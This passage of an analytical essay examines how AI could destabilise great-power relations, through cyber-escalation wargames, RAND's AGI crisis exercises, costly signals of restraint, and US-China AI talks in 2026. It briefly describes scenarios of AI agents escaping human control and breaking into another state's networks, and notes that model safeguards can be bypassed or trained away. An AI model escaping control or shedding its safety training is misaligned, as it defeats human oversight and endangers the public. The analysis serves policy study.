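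Later events fit the pattern in the table. In 2017 Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, which was already fighting Russian-backed forces, spread around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded, a Russian cyberattack cut off a satellite network that Ukraine used. Russia was less restrained in a war than most states have been in peacetime, though neither attack was decisive.

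How a victim would respond also affects whether an attacker holds back. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate by force after a cyberattack than after other attacks with the same effects. Slides by Schneider, published by the research company NSI (2018), describe an experiment of this kind. Respondents read one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. The experiment varied the method separately from the harm, so a milder response to the cyber version cannot simply reflect less damage.

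This gap may keep a crisis from getting worse. *What do we know about cyber escalation* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer governments a way out of escalation. But if State A expects State B to respond mildly, A has less reason to hold back. B might also respond much more strongly to a national blackout than to damage at one power plant.

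### A wargame with a weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested what people do when they may be able to stop an enemy from striking back. The researchers ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In the second, it had invaded and was considering a nuclear attack.

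Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a cyber weapon with a high chance of disabling the neighbour's nuclear launch ability for an unknown time. The second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third had an exploit and learned that the neighbour had one too, and the fourth had no exploit and was not told of one.

| The team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
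|---|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had an exploit and was vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable | 28% | None given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None given | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. If the four groups were about the same size, the 21 and 11 per cent in the second scenario represent only about six and three teams. That is too few to measure the size of the effect, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. If the exploit had made no difference, all nine teams would have been in the half with exploits in only about one game in 500.

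The exploit also led to attacks by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other operations such as air strikes. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues think players were overconfident. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players trusted the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability.

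Being vulnerable made many teams more cautious, contrary to the fear that a state would launch its missiles before losing control of them. Some teams doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. But several protected their ability to retaliate by automating the launch or giving junior commanders the authority to launch. One told its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command network, even a non-nuclear one.

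Mutual vulnerability encouraged some restraint while the stakes were low. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it, and teams that also had a vulnerability used theirs about half as often. That restraint disappeared once the neighbour had invaded. The norm against using nuclear weapons held up much better. Even among teams with an exploit and no vulnerability, 79 per cent did not use nuclear weapons in the second scenario. Players felt no comparable reluctance about cyberattacks on nuclear command, and many thought these attacks were less likely to escalate because they were covert. The language models in Payne's simulations reached the nuclear level far more often, although the games differ too much for a fair comparison.

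Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the structure of a network determines what a cyberattack can do, and that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A government that spread its network over many independent routes could make an attacker less confident, and less confident players in this game would probably have been more restrained.

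### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises deal with AI more directly. In each, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior advisers to the American president during an invented crisis. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, and says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness".

In "Two Moonshots", a game RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. According to Predd and colleagues, belief in a first-mover advantage made some players more aggressive and affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up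 America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

The scenario "Robot Insurgency" begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act assertively to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China. The United States could not easily do both. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) add in RAND's report on the scenario that uncertainty about further attacks would push players towards aggressive and preventive measures. In the second half, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, so an early strike on China would have hit the wrong target and lost the United States a partner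 it needed.

In a third scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons. According to RAND's *Viral Uplift* report, the 119 participants in ten runs gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated what should justify escalation, and whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only added to it.

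None of these three scenarios tests whether players would use a weapon that nobody else has. The exercises are better evidence of what makes advisers want to act, such as a belief in first-mover advantage or fear of another attack, than of whether a leader would strike.

### From players to leaders

Players know that nobody will die if they choose badly, which may make them reckless, or cautious if they want to look responsible in front of colleagues. So a 9 per cent rate of nuclear use in a game does not mean a 9 per cent risk in a real crisis. Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy because the same artificial conditions affect every team, so the finding that exploits encouraged escalation is stronger than any single percentage from the game.

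The research method can also affect the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey with SIGNAL, an experimental wargame, to see whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses made escalation more likely. They seemed to do so in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the game. Players in the game, unlike survey respondents, had to live with their earlier moves and an opponent's replies. Like the survey, the game by Schneider and colleagues had no live opponent, so its teams never learned whether their exploit had worked or what the neighbour did next.

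Experience helps, but most players have never held high office. Of the roughly 50 people who took part in the four runs of "Robot Insurgency", seven were current or former senior government principals. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising and emphasise that AI races are destabilising and that cooperation is important. Their evidence is the experience of the people who ran the games, which helps identify recurring mistakes but cannot show how often real governments would make them.

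Groups also usually make the decisions in these games. One player in the game by Schneider and colleagues wanted to use nuclear weapons and reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". By contrast, an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent.

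## How a leading state could prove that it will hold back

A president with sole authority to order an attack can also decide against one, but a rival cannot see that decision. Eisenhower's government rejected preventive war in 1954 in a policy paper that was classified and so did not reassure Moscow. State B may likewise attack State A's AI programme out of fear, even if A does not intend to use its lead against B.

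Patell and Guest say that B most fears "trampling", in which A uses a decisive advantage from AI to threaten B's survival as a state. They define restraint as a decision not to trample a rival even if doing so would be easy. It does not require A to stop developing AI or to give up its lead. They argue that a promise of restraint would serve the United States, though some Americans might see it as a concession to an adversary, because a preventive war would do great harm even to the winner. They also note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

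### Why good behaviour today proves little

B can watch how A behaves now, but it needs to know how A would behave with far more power. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A's growth can also weaken penalties. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, but it would be only about 0.3 per cent if AI made that economy ten times larger.

The type-shift problem is that A's aims may change. In game theory, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, here how much its leaders want to dominate their rivals. Elections replace leaders, and the same leaders may want more once domination is within reach. Suppose B would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated. B is then better off waiting only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is below 20 per cent. If each election has a 15 per cent chance of bringing an aggressive government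 to power, B can tolerate a lead that lasts through one election. If the lead lasts through two, the chance of at least one such government rises to about 28 per cent, and B is better off attacking.

A lead that B expects to be short is therefore less frightening, and A's promise has to hold only until B catches up.

### Four costly signals

Private assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive government can give them as easily as a restrained one. A costly signal is an action whose cost either gives the rival evidence about a state's intentions or changes what the state will later want to do. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

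A state ties its hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. A could declare that it will never use AI to violate another country's sovereignty, and write that rule into its models' specifications, the documents that describe how the models should behave. Breaking the promise would damage A's reputation. But voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that could dominate the world might care little about its reputation abroad.

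A sunk cost is one that the state pays now, whatever it does later. For example, A might pay for research on making AI models follow the sovereignty rule. An instalment cost is one that the state will pay later, whatever it does, such as the yearly wages of a team that audits those models. B would learn little from either, partly because A's companies and government want obedient models anyway.

A reducible cost is one that a state can recover by behaving well. For example, the leading state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

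Suppose an aggressive government in A would gain 100 by trampling B, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The table shows each government's payoff if B does not attack and sending the signal lowers that payoff by 120.

| Signal | Restrained government | Aggressive government, if it holds back | Aggressive government, if it tramples B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Sunk cost | −120 | −120 | −20 |
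| Instalment cost | −120 | −120 | −20 |
| Reducible cost | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The penalty and the deposit of chips make an aggressive government hold back, because it would lose 20 by trampling B. Sunk and instalment costs don't restrain such a government, because it pays 120 whether or not it tramples B, and it can recover most of that only by trampling B.

Sunk costs also fail to show B whether A's government is restrained or aggressive. If A would lose 20 in a preventive war, a restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid one. An aggressive government would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to gain 100 later. Any sunk cost too large for an aggressive government to accept would therefore be too large for a restrained one.

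A very large penalty can expose an aggressive government in one special case. Suppose the government is so worried about B catching up that it would lose 30 by leaving its lead unused. With a penalty of 150, it would lose 50 if it promised restraint and then used its lead against B, and 30 if it kept the promise. It would rather refuse to promise and fight now, because it would then lose only 20. A restrained government would sign, so B could take a refusal as a sign of aggression. But few governments would reveal their intentions by choosing a war they could avoid.

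A deposit of chips has practical problems too. If A gets it back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. Chips that are valuable today may be worth little to a state with much better AI, so Patell and Guest suggest that historical treasures might keep their value better. A might also take the deposit back by force, although it would have to attack the host country and B at the same time. American policy is moving away from placing chips abroad. In November 2026 President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

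### When a small penalty is enough

Suppose A promises not to exploit a decisive lead, and the penalty for breaking that promise is only 10. If A is certain to gain the lead and exploiting it is worth 100, A still gains 90 by breaking its word. B can work this out, so the promise does not reassure B.

In practice B may doubt that A will ever have such a lead. If B sees a 25 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 20 per cent chance that A would get it if so, the overall chance is 5 per cent. Suppose B would lose 100 if A trampled it, and would lose 4 by attacking to prevent this. If B assumes that A would use its advantage, it expects to lose 5 by waiting, so it attacks. Now suppose B sees a 30 per cent chance that A's leaders would gain less than 10 from trampling it. The penalty would restrain those leaders, so B's expected loss from waiting falls to 3.5 and it waits.

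The small penalty changes B's decision only within a narrow range of probabilities. Suppose B would lose 20 by attacking. If B thought A's advantage 5 per cent likely, it would wait even without a promise. If B thought it 50 per cent likely, the promise would lower B's expected loss only from 50 to 35, and B would attack with or without it. A modest promise therefore works only while B doubts that A will gain the advantage, and those doubts may disappear as A's AI improves. This gives A reason to build stronger commitments early, while weak ones still work.

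Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures for the United States. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. It could stop the Pentagon from hiding secret programmes for AI-derived weapons from most members of the congressional committees that oversee it. Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as one involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, and an attack by AI agents on a power grid might meet neither condition.

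Measures like these can backfire if B takes them as a sign that new weapons are coming. In the example, a new rule on secret AI weapons might raise B's estimate of A's chance of a decisive advantage from 5 to 6 per cent. Even with the promise, B's expected loss would then be 4.2, and B would attack.

### Making an attack impossible

Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for a state to trample its rivals later. For example, A could build AI models that cannot design wonder weapons, or that refuse to do so even when A's own government asks. B would not need to trust A's leaders if it were sure that such a guarantee worked.

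B would find it very hard to be sure. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply undo some of its safety training. B would also have to rule out a secret model in a hidden data centre, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power throughout A's territory. Even a model with no obvious military skills could help with ordinary research that leads to a weapon. A model that followed the rule might also help to build a successor that did not, unless the rule passed reliably from each model to the next. A rule that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because A could not correct it if it proved mistaken.

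A could instead put the limit in its weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack. A shield that could fire only after an enemy attack would have to detect such an attack reliably, even though both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A missile that switched itself off in B's airspace would only need to track its own location, so B could check the limit more easily. But A could not use that missile to retaliate against B either. A would also have to fit such limits to most of its arsenal, because B would worry about any weapons without them.

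A could also accept automatic punishment, such as a system that would cut the power to A's military data centres if it detected a first strike by A. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. With weapons, however, a false alarm could be disastrous, and B could try to disarm A by faking one. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

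### Can a state trust a rival with superintelligence?

Hendrycks and Khoja think promises of this kind cannot work, because "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". In their example, an American promise to use ASI peacefully would not reassure Russia. They therefore rely on the threat of sabotage under MAIM to keep any one state from getting ASI first.

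Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately by demonstrating restraint. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the attempt would succeed. Patell and Guest also doubt that the measures they describe would fully reassure Russia if it were sure that the United States was about to have the only superintelligence and wanted to use it against Russia. They are more hopeful about a case in which Russia is unsure of both, which seems closer to the present situation.

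MAIM also requires trust. A has a reason to stop a dangerous project only if it believes B will then leave A's other work alone. B's promise to do so is easier to test than A's promise to hold back, because A would probably notice renewed sabotage and could restart its project. A's promise faces the commitment problem, since B could not punish A for breaking it.

### Routes that need less trust

Some strategists would rather make states less vulnerable than persuade them to trust each other. Frelinger and Mueller base their "AGI Rideout" strategy on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Under this strategy, the United States would try to avoid disaster however AGI arrived, and to keep as many options as possible open for its later leaders. A tougher AI industry and better defences would help it survive a surprise even if its intelligence about China were poor.

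These preparations protect A, the leading state, but do little to protect B from it. If only A carried them out, B might suspect that A was preparing to attack from behind its new defences. The strategy would be more reassuring if B could adopt it too, since each side could then survive a mistake about the other's intentions.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others did not think it meant to subjugate them. Better intelligence and continued investment would keep the United States from falling far behind without noticing. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, and centres his plan on society-wide resilience, including stronger protection for infrastructure and practice in working through disruptions.

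A pledge not to sabotage a rival's laboratories would be useful, and a breach might be discovered quickly, but the pledge would be little evidence of what the leader would do after winning. Mazarr worries less about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. In that case, neither side has to trust the other with overwhelming power, and modest promises may be enough. If he is wrong about the pace, his plan depends almost entirely on resilience.

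Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose making military AI easier to recognise through an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards for military systems. The standards might include watermarks that outsiders can check, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies could gain from joining if governments paid more for approved systems, helped cover the cost of meeting the standards, or shut other firms out of valuable markets.

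If the standards worked, they would ease the security dilemma, because B could tell whether a tool was meant to repair A's power grid or attack B's. They would probably work better for drones and other weapons that A openly fields than for a decisive weapon developed in secret, because a general-purpose model running on civilian hardware can search for software flaws, and A would have the strongest reason to leave its most dangerous project unmarked. States can hide large weapons programmes, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing an unverified ban.

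### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover other weapons and provided no way to check compliance.

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which set the next exchange for November or earlier. The American announcement did not say when the channel would open. It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what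 each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says each government would first need a system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

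The channel could help in the earlier example, in which agents escape from A's laboratory during a crisis and enter B's early-warning network. The intrusion raised B's estimate of the chance of an attack to 47 per cent, above the one-third at which B would do better to strike first. If A then reports an accident, B's estimate falls only to about 36 per cent, still above one-third, because B thinks A would send this message 95 per cent of the time after a real accident and 60 per cent of the time before an attack, as cover. If A also sends convincing laboratory records, which B would expect to receive 95 per cent of the time after an accident but only 10 per cent of the time before an attack, the estimate falls to about 9 per cent.

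A might not want to send those records because they could reveal how its AI works. Triolo thinks that the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

By November the American side was describing wider plans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced the next day that they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

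Bessent was more specific, saying that the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's version but much vaguer.

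Even a written agreement on human control would not count as restraint in Patell and Guest's sense. It might stop a machine from starting a war by mistake, but a president could personally order a cyberattack on China's power grid and still comply. An unwritten agreement is also a very weak way of tying hands, because either side can deny having broken it.

Other American actions that month gave China reason for doubt. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent remotely. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump also said "Whoever wins SI wins", meaning "super intelligence", at the press conference where he announced the guardrails. A government can compete for a lead and still promise not to abuse it, but it has to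 explain what it means by winning.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. That belief could also make small promises more useful, since a state that expects to catch up needs reassurance for a shorter time.

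The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary, legally unenforceable domestic agreement covering the companies' internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Better controls could make accidents like the Hugging Face attack less likely, which would benefit China too. But Beijing still would not know how the American government meant to use the technology, and controls that make AI follow orders more reliably also make it a more dependable weapon. The auditors could give Beijing useful evidence only if Washington let them share what they found.
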